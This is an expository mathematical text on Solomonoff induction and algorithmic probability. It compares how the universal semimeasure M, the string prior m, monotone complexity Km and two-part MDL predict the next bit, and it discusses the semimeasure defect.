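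Hutter and Muchnik also give a nonconstructive proof. They add an arbitrarily small multiple of another semimeasure to a universal semimeasure M and show that the forecasts of M, the altered semimeasure, or both fail to converge on α. The proof does not establish which. They leave open whether the forecasts of some other universal semimeasure converge on every random sequence.

Lattimore and Hutter proved in *On Martin-Löf Convergence of Solomonoff’s Mixture* that no universal mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities on every Martin-Löf random sequence. The Solomonoff priors are universal mixtures, so choosing a different universal machine does not solve the problem.

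Hutter and Muchnik construct a non-universal lower semicomputable semimeasure W whose forecasts converge to those of μ on every μ-random sequence, for every computable measure μ. W is a mixture of all computable measures and semimeasures that are zero on all sufficiently long strings. On a long random sequence, the contribution of these semimeasures becomes negligible, so the forecasts depend almost entirely on the measures. W does not include, in their original form, semimeasures such as ν that could disturb the forecasts indefinitely.

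However, W has a weaker bound on the total error than M, because its weights decrease exponentially along the list of semimeasures. For the thousandth source in the list, the bound on the expected total error is about 735 for W and about 12 plus a constant for M.

The exceptions for M disappear if we require a stronger form of randomness. The total error along a sequence does not define a Martin-Löf test, because the forecasts of M are ratios, which we cannot in general approximate from below. With an oracle for the halting problem, we can compute M to any accuracy and so approximate the total error from below. Since the expected total error is finite, the total is finite on every sequence that is random even against tests with this oracle, and M converges on all of these sequences. For the fair coin, they are the 2-random sequences.

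## Why the string prior fails to predict the next bit

For a complete string x drawn from a computable distribution μ, m(x) is a good estimate of μ(x). It can fall below μ(x) by at most a constant factor, and Gács shows that 2^(−K(x)) exceeds μ(x) by a factor of more than 2^k with probability below 2^(−k). But a forecast is a ratio of two values, and their errors may not cancel. If each value may be off by a factor of 1,000 in either direction, the ratio may be off by a factor of a million. Gács therefore replaces m with M before taking the ratio. We could also keep m and look for a better way to turn its values into forecasts.

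### Dividing one value of m by another

The obvious forecast for the bit b after the string x is m(xb)/m(x). A short program turns x into x0, and another turns x0 back into x, so K(x0) and K(x) differ by at most a constant. The same is true of x1. Hence

m(x0) ≍ m(x) ≍ m(x1).

If m(x0) is never more than C times m(x1), then the forecast for a 1, scaled so that the two forecasts add up to 1, satisfies

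m(x1) / (m(x0) + m(x1)) ≥ 1/(1 + C) for every string x.

If C were 1,024, the predicted probability of a 1 would never fall below about one in a thousand, whatever the data. Over a run of a million zeros, these probabilities would sum to at least 975, and the sum would keep growing in proportion to the length of the run. For M, the corresponding sum is finite even over an infinite run of zeros.

These forecasts can lead to bad decisions forever. Suppose getting wet has a loss of 1 and carrying an umbrella has a loss of 1/2,000. With C = 1,024, the ratios of m always put the probability of rain above 1/2,000, so we would carry the umbrella every day in a place where it never rains, and our total loss would grow without limit. The forecasts of M exceed 1/2,000 on only finitely many of those dry days.

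Hutter analysed the function 2^(−K(x)), which equals m(x) up to a constant factor, and showed that it lacks the properties behind the convergence theorem. It does not dominate the source that emits only zeros, because that source gives every run of zeros probability 1, while 2^(−K(0ⁿ)) tends to zero. It is also not monotone, since its values on runs of zeros jump up when the length is a power of two. As the values increase, the ratio used to predict another 0 must exceed 1 at some step. Every continuous semimeasure is monotone, so 2^(−K) is not one.

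Hutter also constructs a machine for which the forecasts do not depend on the data at all. Given any universal prefix machine U′, he defines a new machine U as follows.

- On the input 1p, U prints the output of U′ on p, followed by a 1.
- On the input 00p, U prints the output of U′ on p, followed by a 0.
- On the input 01, U prints the empty string.

The shortest program for x1 on U is one bit longer than the shortest program for x on U′, and the shortest program for x0 is two bits longer, so K(x0) = K(x1) + 1 for every x. Scaled to sum to 1, the forecasts are always 2/3 for a 1 and 1/3 for a 0. If we guess the more probable bit, we always guess 1, and on a sequence of zeros every guess is wrong.

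(U cannot run all the programs of U′ behind one fixed string, because the first bits of its input determine the last bit of its output. We can remove this limitation by giving U′ a codeword of its own within U. If the codeword is long enough, it does not change the shortest programs for non-empty strings.)

Counting all programs instead of only the shortest does not help. On Hutter's machine U′, the programs for x1 have exactly half the total probability of the programs for x, and the programs for x0 have a quarter, so the forecasts are again 2/3 for 1 and 1/3 for 0. These are the forecasts of a fixed biased coin, which gives a thousand zeros a probability of 3^(−1000), or about 10^(−477), whereas a fair coin gives them about 10^(−301).

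The lower bound on the forecast for a 1 holds on every universal machine, but the constant wrong guesses may depend on the choice of machine. Hutter suggests trying to prove that, for every universal machine, there is a computable sequence on which appending the wrong next bit gives the smaller K infinitely often. He left this open in 2005.

How close to M would a function have to be to predict well? Hutter shows that on computable sequences a constant factor is close enough, even if the function is not a semimeasure. Suppose that a function b satisfies a·M(x) ≤ b(x) ≤ c·M(x) for every x, with constants a and c above 0. If v is the wrong next bit after x, then

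b(xv)/b(x) ≤ (c/a)·M(xv)/M(x).

On a computable sequence, the probabilities that the tree prior M assigns to wrong next bits have a finite sum. If a prior b is always within a factor of 4 of M, its forecasts for wrong bits are at most 16 times as large as M's, so their sum is also finite. The string prior does not meet this condition. On a string of n zeros, it is smaller than M by a factor of about 2^(K(n)), but on the same string followed by a 1, it is smaller by only a constant factor. Its forecast for a 1 after n zeros is the second value divided by the first, which is about 2^(K(n)) times M's forecast.

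### Supplying the length

This factor comes from the bits needed to describe the length of the run. We can remove the need for these bits by giving the machine n, the length of the string x, as side information, which leads to the function 2^(−K(x|n)).

As we saw when comparing K with KM, this function is at least a constant times M(x), so it dominates every source that M dominates. But Hutter points out that it still predicts poorly. K(x0|n+1) and K(x1|n+1) differ by at most a constant, so the forecasts again never approach certainty. He adds that one can adjust this constant as desired by choosing a suitable machine.

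Domination is not enough here because the function is not a semimeasure on the tree. A single program can print n zeros and then a 1 for any n when given the length n + 1, so every string 0ⁿ1 has a value above some fixed constant c. None of these strings is a prefix of another, so in a semimeasure on the tree their values would add up to at most 1. At most 1/c of them could then have values above c, but here all of them do.

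The values at any one depth add up to at most 1, since they come from prefix-free programs given the same string length, but they do not limit the values at the next depth. Among semimeasures, a larger function dominates more sources and predicts better. Hutter uses 2^(−K(x|n)) to show that this rule does not extend to functions that are not semimeasures.

### Fixing a horizon

In the last construction, the side information changes with every new bit. Suppose instead that we choose a horizon N in advance, say a million bits, and give the machine this number throughout. For a string x of at most N bits, let

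R_N(x) = Σ m(z|N), where the sum runs over all strings z of length N that begin with x.

If x is shorter than N, each of these strings continues x with a 0 or a 1, so R_N(x) = R_N(x0) + R_N(x1). The two ratios R_N(xb)/R_N(x) are therefore conditional probabilities that sum to 1.

These forecasts are good. The main step in showing this comes from a study of compression, *Some Equivalences Between Shannon Entropy and Kolmogorov Complexity* (Leung-Yan-Cheong and Cover, 1978). The entropy of a source μ on strings of length N is the average of −log μ(z), and no prefix-free code has a shorter average codeword. Leung-Yan-Cheong and Cover prove that, for computable μ, the average of K(z|N) exceeds the entropy by at most a constant that depends on μ but not on N.

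Their proof constructs a prefix machine that receives N and prints each string z of length N with probability μ(z), by dividing up the interval from 0 to 1 as in the first construction of m. The universal machine can imitate it by means of one fixed string, which is the same for every N. Hence there is a constant c > 0 such that

m(z|N) ≥ c·μ(z) for every N and every string z of length N.

(In their version the machine receives a shortest program for N instead of N itself, but the argument is the same.)

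Leung-Yan-Cheong and Cover do not apply this inequality to forecasting, but we can do so by adding it up over all z that begin with x. Since μ is a measure, the result is

R_N(x) ≥ c·μ(x) for every x of at most N bits.

The proof of Solomonoff's convergence theorem then works for R_N up to depth N. If the machine first reads a program for μ, we can take c to be 2^(−K(μ)), up to a fixed factor. The expected squared errors over the first N bits therefore sum to at most K(μ)·ln 2 plus a constant for every N, which is the same bound as for M.

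So we can predict with the string prior if we know the number N of bits we will have to predict, but the forecasts depend on N. We can calculate the size of this effect for a run of n zeros with n < N.

- R_N(0ⁿ) lies between a positive constant and 1, because a short program can print N zeros when it receives N.
- R_N(0ⁿ1) is at most a constant times m(n|N), because the strings 0ⁿ1 exclude one another and their values add up to at most 1.
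- R_N(0ⁿ1) is also at least a constant times m(n|N), because a short program can convert n and N into 0ⁿ1 followed by zeros up to length N.

The probability of a 1 after n zeros is therefore

R_N(1 | 0ⁿ) ≍ m(n|N).

The value of m(n|N) is large when n is easy to describe given N. If n = N − 1 or n = N/2, it is above a fixed constant, however large N is. For most n between N/2 and N, it is of the order of 1/N. After about a million zeros, the forecast probability of a 1 might thus be of the order of one in a million with one horizon, but above a fixed constant with a horizon one bit beyond the data.

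We therefore cannot keep moving the horizon as the data arrive. With N = n + 1 at every step, the forecasts are again the ratios of 2^(−K(x|n)), up to a constant factor, and the forecast for a 1 never approaches zero. A horizon of twice the current length gives the same result on a run of zeros. A fixed horizon avoids this problem because the large forecasts occur at only a few values of n and their total is bounded, but it gives no forecasts beyond the N-th bit.

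If we do not know the horizon N, the Bayesian approach is to use a mixture, the sum of m(N)·R_N(x) over all N from the length of x upwards. If the machine is given a shortest program for N, as in the paper by Leung-Yan-Cheong and Cover, then m(N)·m(z|N) ≍ m(z) for every z of length N. The mixture is therefore, up to a constant factor, the sum of m(z) over all strings z that begin with x.

### Adding up all extensions

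This is the extension sum Mc(x) that we used earlier to compare m with M. Hutter traces it to a 1974 report by Thomas Cover on universal gambling schemes and lists it among the functions whose predictive properties remained to be investigated. We can use the bounds proved so far to work out how it predicts.

Recall that the extension sum is a continuous semimeasure and that

Mc(x) = m(x) + Mc(x0) + Mc(x1).

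The string ends at x with probability m(x)/Mc(x), and otherwise it continues with a 0 or a 1. This correctly derives next-bit probabilities from a distribution over complete strings. 0ⁿ and 0ⁿ1 are no longer competing outcomes, but the forecasts still depend on the assumption that the data will end at some point.

Leung-Yan-Cheong and Cover define a related quantity based on a single program. The extension complexity of x is the length of the shortest halting program whose output begins with x, and they introduce it as "useful in prediction and inference". They prove that K(x) exceeds it by at most K(n) plus a constant, where n is the length of x. The same bound holds for KM. Since the program has to halt, the extension complexity tends to infinity along every sequence, even the sequence of all zeros.

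The extension sum also tends to zero along every sequence, as we saw for halting programs, so it does not dominate the source that emits only zeros. It is therefore not a universal continuous semimeasure.

A small example with computable weights shows how this affects the forecasts. For k = 1, 2, 3, …, let

a(k) = 1/(k(k + 1)).

These weights add up to 1. We give the weight a(k) to the finite string that consists of k − 1 zeros and then a 1, so that 1 has weight 1/2, 01 has 1/6, 001 has 1/12, and so on. The probability that the output begins with n zeros is the sum of a(k) from k = n + 1 onwards, which is 1/(n + 1). The probability that it begins with n zeros and a 1 is a(n + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives

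probability of a 1 after n zeros = 1/(n + 2).

Laplace's mixture gives the same forecasts on runs of zeros. Each forecast is small when n is large, but their sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … is infinite.

Now we halve all these weights and give the other half of the probability to the endless sequence of zeros. The output begins with n zeros with probability 1/2 + 1/(2(n + 1)), and with n zeros and a 1 with probability a(n + 1)/2. This time

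probability of a 1 after n zeros = 1/(n + 2)²,

and the sum over all n is π²/6 − 1, or about 0.64.

| Zeros seen so far | Probability of a 1, finite strings only | Probability of a 1, half the weight on endless zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 1/12 | 1/144 |
| 1,000 | 1/1,002 | 1/1,004,004 |
| Total of the first million forecasts | 13.4 | 0.64 |

The two mixtures differ even more in their predictions about the distant future. After a thousand zeros, the first, like Laplace's mixture, gives a probability of about 1/2 to another thousand zeros and probability 0 to the zeros continuing for ever. The second gives these outcomes probabilities of 99.95 per cent and 1001/1002.

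The extension sum behaves like the first mixture, with weights of m in place of a. Let r(n) be the tail of the string prior on the numbers,

r(n) = m(n) + m(n + 1) + m(n + 2) + …

Mc(0ⁿ1) lies between m(0ⁿ1) and a constant times M(0ⁿ1), and both of these are ≍ m(n), so Mc(0ⁿ1) ≍ m(n) too. An extension of 0ⁿ is either a run of k zeros or a string that begins with k zeros and a 1, for some k ≥ n. Adding up over all these k gives Mc(0ⁿ) ≍ r(n). The probability of a 1 after n zeros is therefore

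Mc(1 | 0ⁿ) ≍ m(n)/r(n).

For M, the corresponding forecast is ≍ m(n), and the sum over all n is finite. Dividing by the shrinking tail r(n) makes the sum infinite. To see this, we add up m(k)/r(k) from k = n to k = N. Since r(k) is at most r(n), the result is at least

(r(n) − r(N + 1))/r(n),

which tends to 1 as N grows. However many terms we leave out at the start, the rest add up to at least 1, which is impossible for a series with a finite sum. An infinite total does not tell us whether the individual forecasts tend to zero. In the small example they do, even though their total is infinite.

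### How much the extension sum loses

The extension sum still predicts far better than the ratios of m. As a mixture over horizons, it gives the horizons that have not yet passed a total weight of r(n), and for each of them R_N(x) is at least c·μ(x). So for any computable measure μ and any string x of length n, we have

Mc(x) ≥ c′·2^(−K(μ))·r(n)·μ(x),

where the constant c′ > 0 does not depend on μ or x. The proof of the convergence theorem applies again, with an additional factor of r(n) in the domination step. The expected squared errors of Mc over the first n bits therefore add up to at most

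K(μ)·ln 2 + ln(1/r(n)) + a constant.

The middle term tends to infinity, but extremely slowly. The tail r(n) is at least m(k) for every k ≥ n, so it stays large as long as some number at or above n has a short description. For any n up to 2^1000, r(n) is at least m(2^1000), and we found earlier that 2^1000 has a description of about 17 bits plus a constant. The middle term is then at most about 12 plus a constant.

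Let f be any computable function that increases to infinity, however slowly. We can describe a number above n by specifying a whole number j slightly larger than f(n) and taking the first point at which f reaches j. This description takes at most about 2 log j bits plus a constant, which is less than f(n) for large n, so −log r(n) is also less than f(n).

The average squared error per bit thus tends to zero for every computable source, and for any realistic amount of data the bound is only slightly weaker than the one for M. However, the extension sum has no finite bound that holds for all sequence lengths. On a computable sequence, the amounts by which M's forecasts for the correct bits fall short of 1 have a finite sum. For Mc this sum is infinite on every sequence, because the product of its forecasts for the correct bits tends to zero, which would be impossible if the sum were finite.

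### Removing the probability of an ending

Part of this shortfall is the probability that the string ends. If we know that the data will continue, we can remove it by scaling the two forecasts at each node so that they add up to 1:

a′(b | x) = Mc(xb) / (Mc(x0) + Mc(x1)).

The measure a′ is 1 at the root, and its value at any other string is the product of the forecasts along the path to that string. Andreev and Kumok showed that the sum of m(x)/a′(x) along every path is at most 1.

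Their proof works backwards from a fixed depth. Suppose that from each child xb onwards, the terms on any path add up to at most Mc(xb)/a′(xb). This is true at the final depth, since m is never larger than Mc. Because a′ divides a′(x) in proportion to the extension sums,

Mc(xb)/a′(xb) = (Mc(x0) + Mc(x1))/a′(x) for either child.

Adding the term m(x)/a′(x) gives Mc(x)/a′(x), so the same bound holds from x onwards. At the root, the bound is Mc(root), which is at most 1.

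Scaling never lowers a forecast, so a′(x) is at least Mc(x), and the error bound for the extension sum also holds for a′. But a′ still gives the endless sequence of zeros probability zero, however many zeros have already appeared. Its probability of a 1 after n zeros is at least as large as Mc's, so these probabilities still sum to infinity, and the product of the forecasts for another 0 therefore tends to zero.

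Also, a′ cannot be approximated from below. If it were lower semicomputable, M would dominate it, and the sum of m(x)/M(x) would be bounded along every path, which Andreev and Kumok's main theorem rules out.

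## Predicting from the shortest program alone

By the coding theorem, the shortest program for a finite string contributes at least a fixed fraction of the string's total probability m(x). If the same were true on the binary tree, we could replace M, a sum over infinitely many programs, with its largest term. We would then predict using the shortest program that fits the data and ignore all the others, which would be a literal application of Occam's razor.

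The length of this program is the monotone complexity:

Km(x) = the length of the shortest program whose output on the universal monotone machine begins with x.

The program need not halt. Its weight 2^(−Km(x)) is one of the terms in the sum for M(x), so KM(x) ≤ Km(x). A program that prints x and halts also has an output that begins with x, so

KM(x) ≤ Km(x) ≤ K(x) + a constant.

For a string of n zeros, KM and Km stay bounded as n grows, while K tends to infinity. In 1973, Levin conjectured that Km and KM agree up to a constant on all strings, which would be a coding theorem for the tree. According to Hutter, Levin could prove this only up to a logarithmic term.

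### Why many programs can outweigh the shortest one

A k-bit program occupies a single stretch of length 2^(−k) in the interval from 0 to 1, but the programs that lead to a node may occupy many separate stretches. In the earlier allocation example, node 0's probability of 1/2 was split between two separate stretches, so its shortest programs, 00 and 10, had a weight of only 1/4 each. If the same probability had been split into 1,024 equal pieces with gaps between them, each program would have had a weight of 1/2048.

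On strings, we had room to give x new, shorter codewords as its total grew, because the values of P add up to at most 1. On the tree, the same probability is counted again at every level, so assigning new codewords separately at each level could use one unit of space per level. To save space, we have to let a codeword for x also produce an extension of x. But once it has produced x0, we can't use it for x1, and we may not know in advance whether it will be needed for x0 or x1.

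Reusing codewords works well if we consider only the strings with M(x) > 2^(−k) for one fixed k. A program can list these strings, and we assign them k-bit codewords as they appear.

1. If the new string is a prefix of the current output of some codeword, we do nothing.
2. If it extends the current output of some codeword, we lengthen that output to match it.
3. Otherwise, we give it a new codeword.

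None of the current outputs is ever a prefix of another. Each has a probability above 2^(−k), so there are always fewer than 2^k of them, and we never run out of codewords. A machine that first reads a self-delimiting description of k can therefore reach x with k further bits. Taking k to be the first whole number above KM(x), we get

Km(x) ≤ KM(x) + K(k) + a constant.

Km and KM thus differ by at most a logarithmic term. Karpovich, in *Monotone complexity of a pair*, gives the upper bound as (1 + ε)·log KM(x) plus a constant, for a small ε > 0.

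In 1983, Gács disproved Levin's conjecture by showing that the difference is unbounded. To prove this, it is enough to construct a lower semicomputable continuous semimeasure that exceeds 2^(−Km) by arbitrarily large factors, since M dominates it. The construction can run the universal machine's programs and, as they produce output, assign probability to branches that the short programs have not taken.

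Day (2009), in *Increasing the Gap between Descriptional Complexity and Algorithmic Probability*, improved the lower bound. Karpovich (2009) reports that the difference can be as large as log log n on strings of length n. For a million bits, log log n is about 4.3 and log n is about 20, so the lower bound is still well below the upper bound. The gap can be larger for pairs of binary strings, where Karpovich shows that monotone complexity can exceed a priori complexity by α times the logarithm of the total length, for every α < 1.

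### Where the two complexities agree

For a computable measure μ, we can calculate the boundaries in advance and give each node x a single stretch of length μ(x). This stretch contains the stretch of some program that is at least a quarter as long. If the machine first reads a program for μ, we get

Km(x) ≤ −log μ(x) + K(μ) + a constant.

So 2^(−Km) dominates every computable measure, with the same constant as M up to a fixed factor. But by Gács's result, it does not dominate M.

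If a sequence is Martin-Löf random for μ, then M(x) is at most a constant times μ(x) for every prefix x, so KM(x) is at least −log μ(x) minus a constant. Together with the bound above, this shows that Km and KM differ along the sequence by at most a constant that depends on the sequence. Levin proved this in 1973. *Algorithmic randomness and monotone complexity on product space* (2009) also shows the converse, that a sequence is random for μ if Km stays within a constant of −log μ on its prefixes.

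On data from a computable source, 2^(−Km) thus stays within a constant factor of M with probability 1, so we might expect it to predict about as well as M.

### Forecasts for a computable sequence

The forecast for the bit b after x is

2^(−Km(xb)) / 2^(−Km(x)) = 2^(Km(x) − Km(xb)).

If we guess the bit with the larger forecast, we choose the continuation with the shorter program. Hutter calls this one-part minimum description length (MDL). Km is a whole number that never decreases as the string grows, so every forecast is 1, 1/2, 1/4 or a smaller power of 1/2.

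Suppose the shortest program for an infinite sequence has s bits. Along the sequence, Km starts at 0, never exceeds s, and increases by at least 1 each time it changes, so it changes at most s times. At all remaining steps, the forecast for the true next bit is exactly 1, whereas M never gives that bit a probability of exactly 1.

If a semimeasure gives the true bit a forecast of 1, it must give the false bit a forecast of 0. But 2^(−Km) is not a semimeasure, and it can give both bits a forecast of 1. This happens when the shortest program for the true sequence is no shorter than some program that produces the same data and then the wrong bit.

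Hutter builds a universal machine on which this happens many times. With s = 3, the machine works as follows.

- On input 000, it writes zeros for ever.
- On the six inputs from 001 to 110, it writes 1, 01, 001, 0001, 00001 and 000001 respectively.
- After 111, it runs another universal machine on the rest of the input.

The last rule is there only to make the machine universal. In the table below, the true sequence is all zeros, and the column for M leaves out the programs that begin with 111.

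| Zeros seen | Forecast for 0 from 2^(−Km) | Forecast for 1 from 2^(−Km) | Forecast for 1 from M |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |

After two zeros, for example, five three-bit programs still agree with the data, and only one of them writes a 1 next, so M's forecast for a 1 is 1/5. The forecast from 2^(−Km) depends only on the lengths of the shortest programs for 00 and 001. Both lengths are 3, so the forecast is 1. Over the six steps, the forecasts for the false bit add up to 5.125 for 2^(−Km) and to about 1.59 for M.

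For general s, the false bit has a forecast of 1 at 2^s − 3 steps. (Hutter counts 2^s − 2, but at the first step Km of the empty string is 0, so the forecast is only 2^(−s).) The corresponding forecasts of M add up to about s·ln 2. With s = 64, the sum is about 44 for M and about 1.8·10^19 for 2^(−Km). Scaling the two bits' forecasts under 2^(−Km) to add up to 1 does not help much, since each is then 1/2 at nearly all of these steps.

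Hutter answers the objection that nobody would choose such a machine by noting that the machine run after the final codeword can be any universal machine we consider reasonable. That machine's programs then need only 64 extra bits, a constant that the theory normally ignores. He leaves open whether some universal machines avoid these errors, and expects that any that do would be natural in other respects too.

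The forecasts for false bits tend to zero. Strings that first differ from the true sequence at different steps cannot begin the same sequence, so their values of M add up to at most 1, and so do their values of 2^(−Km). Each forecast for a false bit is one of these values divided by a number no smaller than 2^(−s), so these forecasts add up to at most 2^s. For a sequence with a 500-bit program, this bound does not rule out a forecast of 1 for the false bit at each of the first 2^500 steps. Hutter also proves a bound proportional to s³, but its constant depends on the machine and can be exponentially large.

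### Forecasts for a random source

If the source is random, the forecasts of 2^(−Km) may never converge. Every forecast is a power of 1/2, so if a coin gives a 1 with probability 3/8, the nearest possible forecasts are 1/4 and 1/2. The forecast for a 1 is therefore wrong by at least 1/8 at every step, for every sequence and every universal machine.

Scaling also leaves gaps between the possible forecasts. The ratio of the forecasts for 0 and 1 is still a power of two, so the scaled forecast for a 1 can be 1/5, 1/3, 1/2 or 2/3, but no value between them. If a coin gives a 1 with probability 5/12, the error is at least 1/12 at every step.

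These errors can also lead to worse decisions. Suppose it rains with probability 2/5 each day, and we have three options, with losses taken from one of Hutter's examples.

| Option | Loss if it rains | Loss if it is dry | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 1 | 0 | 2/5 |
| Umbrella | 3/8 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Heavy raincoat | 0 | 2/3 | 2/5 |

The umbrella is the best option, but we would take it only if the forecast probability of rain were between 3/8 and 7/16, and no scaled forecast of 2^(−Km) lies in this range. We therefore choose one of the other two options every day, and our expected loss each day is 16/15 of the minimum. With M, the forecasts converge to 2/5 with probability 1, so we eventually take the umbrella every day.

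On another of Hutter's machines, ignoring the longer programs biases the forecasts toward 0. If the first input bit is 1, the machine copies the rest of the input to the output, but it holds back any 1s until the next 0 arrives. The input 1x0 therefore produces x0, but producing x1 takes at least 1x10, which is one bit longer. Scaled to sum to 1, the forecasts from 2^(−Km) are 2/3 for a 0 and 1/3 for a 1, even if the data come from a fair coin.

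M also counts the inputs 1x110, 1x1110 and so on, all of which produce x1. The weights of 1x10, 1x110, 1x1110, … are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … of the weight of 1x0. They add up to the weight of 1x0, so M forecasts 1/2 for each bit. Hutter makes the machine universal by having it run another universal machine after a long string of zeros in the input. With high probability, this does not change the forecasts of 2^(−Km).

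Hutter concludes that two priors can be close without giving similar predictions. On a random sequence, 2^(−Km) and M differ by at most a constant factor, but their ratio can change from step to step within that bound, and each change affects the forecast. The forecast also depends on strings that branch off from the sequence, where the two priors may not be close. Hutter accepts Vitányi and Li's theorem, which holds up to a constant factor, but shows that it does not support their conclusion that choosing the continuation with the smallest Km is asymptotically as good as choosing the most probable one.

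He doesn't claim that Km fails on sequences we meet in practice, and he thinks modest extra assumptions about the source or the losses might be enough to make it work.

### Choosing a hypothesis instead of a program

One-part MDL has to encode the source's random choices in the program. Two-part MDL, which Vitányi and Li recommend for choosing a single hypothesis, keeps the hypothesis probabilistic. It chooses the ν that minimises K(ν) − log ν(x), which is also the ν that maximises 2^(−K(ν))·ν(x). This maximum is the largest term in Levin's mixture, whereas 2^(−Km(x)) is the largest term in Solomonoff's sum over programs. If we allow all lower semicomputable continuous semimeasures as hypotheses, M is one of them, so the largest term in Levin's mixture is always at least a constant times M(x), and the unbounded gap that Gács found does not arise.

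Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, distinguish two ways of predicting with such hypotheses. The static predictor finds the best hypothesis for the data x and uses its forecast. The dynamic predictor finds the largest term separately for x, x0 and x1, then divides the terms for x0 and x1 by the term for x.

We can compare the static and dynamic forecasts on the earlier mixture of a fair coin with weight 0.99 and an all-zeros source with weight 0.01. After six zeros, the coin still has the larger term, so the static forecast for a 1 is 1/2. After seven, the all-zeros source has the larger term, so the static forecast for a 1 drops to zero. At that point, the dynamic forecast for a 1 is about 0.28 after scaling, and the full mixture gives about 0.22.

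Static MDL is common in practice. Poland and Hutter point out that fitting a neural network with a penalty against overfitting, then predicting from the fitted network alone, amounts to an approximate search for a two-part MDL hypothesis.

Two-part MDL converges to the true probabilities with probability 1 if the true source is a measure in the hypothesis class. Poland and Hutter have a short proof for the dynamic predictor on the bits that actually occur. Let ξ(x) be the full mixture and ρ(x) its largest term. If we remove the best hypothesis at x from the mixture, the remaining terms form a semimeasure. At each of x0 and x1, the largest term is at least as large as the removed hypothesis's term there, so ξ − ρ is also a semimeasure.

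The ratio of any semimeasure to the true measure μ converges along the sequence with probability 1. So ξ/μ and (ξ − ρ)/μ both converge, and so does their difference, ρ/μ. The limit of ρ/μ is positive because ρ is always at least μ multiplied by μ's weight. The ratio between successive values of ρ/μ therefore tends to 1, and this ratio is the forecast for the bit that occurs divided by its true probability. A longer argument covers the bits that do not occur and bounds the total error.

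Two-part MDL can converge extremely slowly. If the true source has weight w, the expected total squared error is at most ln(1/w) for the full mixture, but the bound for two-part MDL is of the order of 1/w. For a source with a 100-bit description, the bound is about 69 for the mixture and of the order of 10^30 for two-part MDL.

Poland and Hutter show that the bound for two-part MDL cannot be improved by more than a constant factor. Their example uses a class of deterministic sources with equal weights. Suppose there are 1,000 sources. The true one emits only zeros, and each of the others emits its first 1 at a different step from 1 to 999. At each of these steps, one source that predicts a 1 has the same weight as the true source, so the scaled dynamic forecast gives each bit a probability of 1/2. The squared errors add up to about 500, while the bound for the full mixture is ln 1000, or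 about 6.9.

Poland and Hutter show that the exponential bound is also sharp for some classes that contain only coins with different biases. *On the Convergence Speed of MDL Predictions for Bernoulli Sequences* therefore examines which classes of coins allow MDL to predict about as well as the mixture.

The static predictor can also forecast more than one symbol at a time. *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (2009) shows that, with probability 1, the predictor's probabilities for all future events converge uniformly to the true ones. For forecasts of the next h symbols, the expected errors over all time total at most 21·h·2^(K(μ)), where K(μ) is the description length of the true source μ within the class.

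## The probability that goes missing on the tree

After any string x, the forecasts of M for the next bit add up to less than 1, because

M(x0) + M(x1) < M(x) for every string x.

The defect at x is the value at x minus the sum of its children's values. It equals the probability that the universal monotone machine U prints x and then nothing more, either because it halts or because it runs forever without printing another bit. *The Semimeasure Property of Algorithmic Probability* (Campbell, 2013) gives the example of a node with the value 0.6 whose children have the values 0.3 and 0.1. The forecasts are 1/2 for a 0 and 1/6 for a 1, so the missing share, which is the defect divided by the value at the node, is 1/3.

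No general method can tell which programs have finished printing, because a silent program may be waiting for another program to halt. Our estimates of the defect can therefore rise and fall as we simulate U for longer. They rise when another program prints x and fall when a program that had paused at x prints one more bit.

### A trace of the string prior

The defect at x is at least a constant times the string prior of x. To prove this, we build a monotone machine that imitates a universal prefix machine, prints the result if the imitated program halts, and then stops. With coin tosses as input, the output of this machine is exactly x with probability P(x), which is ≍ m(x). U runs the machine with a fixed positive probability, so there is a constant c > 0 such that

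defect at x ≥ c·m(x) for every string x.

For strings x of length n, m(x) is at least a constant times 2^(−K(n))·M(x). From this we can also derive Wood, Sunehag and Hutter's lower bound on the defect of a Solomonoff prior.

The defect can be far larger than m(x), because it also includes the probability of programs that run forever without further output. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane construct strings that we can use to show this in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011).

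1. Choose a number n and start at the root.
2. Approximate M from below until one child of the current node turns out to have a value above 2^(−n).
3. Print the bit that leads to the other child, move there, and return to step 2.

Every move leaves behind a node with a value above 2^(−n), and none of these nodes is a prefix of another, so there are fewer than 2^n moves. The last move leads to a string z whose children each have a value of at most 2^(−n). The program then approximates M forever without printing another bit.

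A fixed program can do all this after reading a shortest description of n, so the defect at z is at least a constant times 2^(−K(n)). Since m(z) ≍ m(z0), and m(z0) is at most a constant times M(z0), m(z) is at most a constant times 2^(−n). For n = 1,000, the defect is at least 2^(−17) and the string prior is at most 2^(−1000), up to constant factors. A program of about 17 bits, plus a constant, can print z and then output nothing more, but a program that also halts after printing z needs about 1,000 bits because it has to specify which move is the last.

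We therefore cannot approximate the defect from below. If we could, m would dominate the defects, because they add up to at most 1 over all strings. With an oracle for the halting problem, however, we can compute M, and hence the defect, to any accuracy. *Limit complexities revisited [once more]* (2012) uses a version of the string prior defined with this oracle, the largest discrete semimeasure that the oracle lets us approximate from below. The defect is therefore at most a constant times that prior. It is also at least a constant times the ordinary m.

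### What the missing probability could mean

Campbell interprets the defect as the probability that the data end. He imagines a black box of unknown origin that stamps 0s and 1s on a tape. Unless we know that the box will never stop, we should forecast three outcomes: a 0, a 1, or no further bits. M already does this if we use the missing probability as the probability that the data end. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* equivalently assigns the missing probability to an extra symbol outside the alphabet.

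Some endings are predictable. Campbell takes an example from the statistician C. S. Wallace, in which a process describes the stable isotopes of the elements in order of atomic weight and stops after lead-208. A good predictor should be able to predict this ending from enough of the data. M can learn such endings because U simulates every computable source, including its chances of ending, with some fixed probability. The domination inequality therefore holds for endings too, and we can extend the proof of the convergence theorem by treating the end as a third outcome.

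The missing share can also represent the absence of a forecast. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* links a semimeasure to the set of all probability measures that give every event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. In Campbell's example, we could then divide the missing third between the two bits in any way, so the probability of a 0 could range from 1/2 to 5/6.

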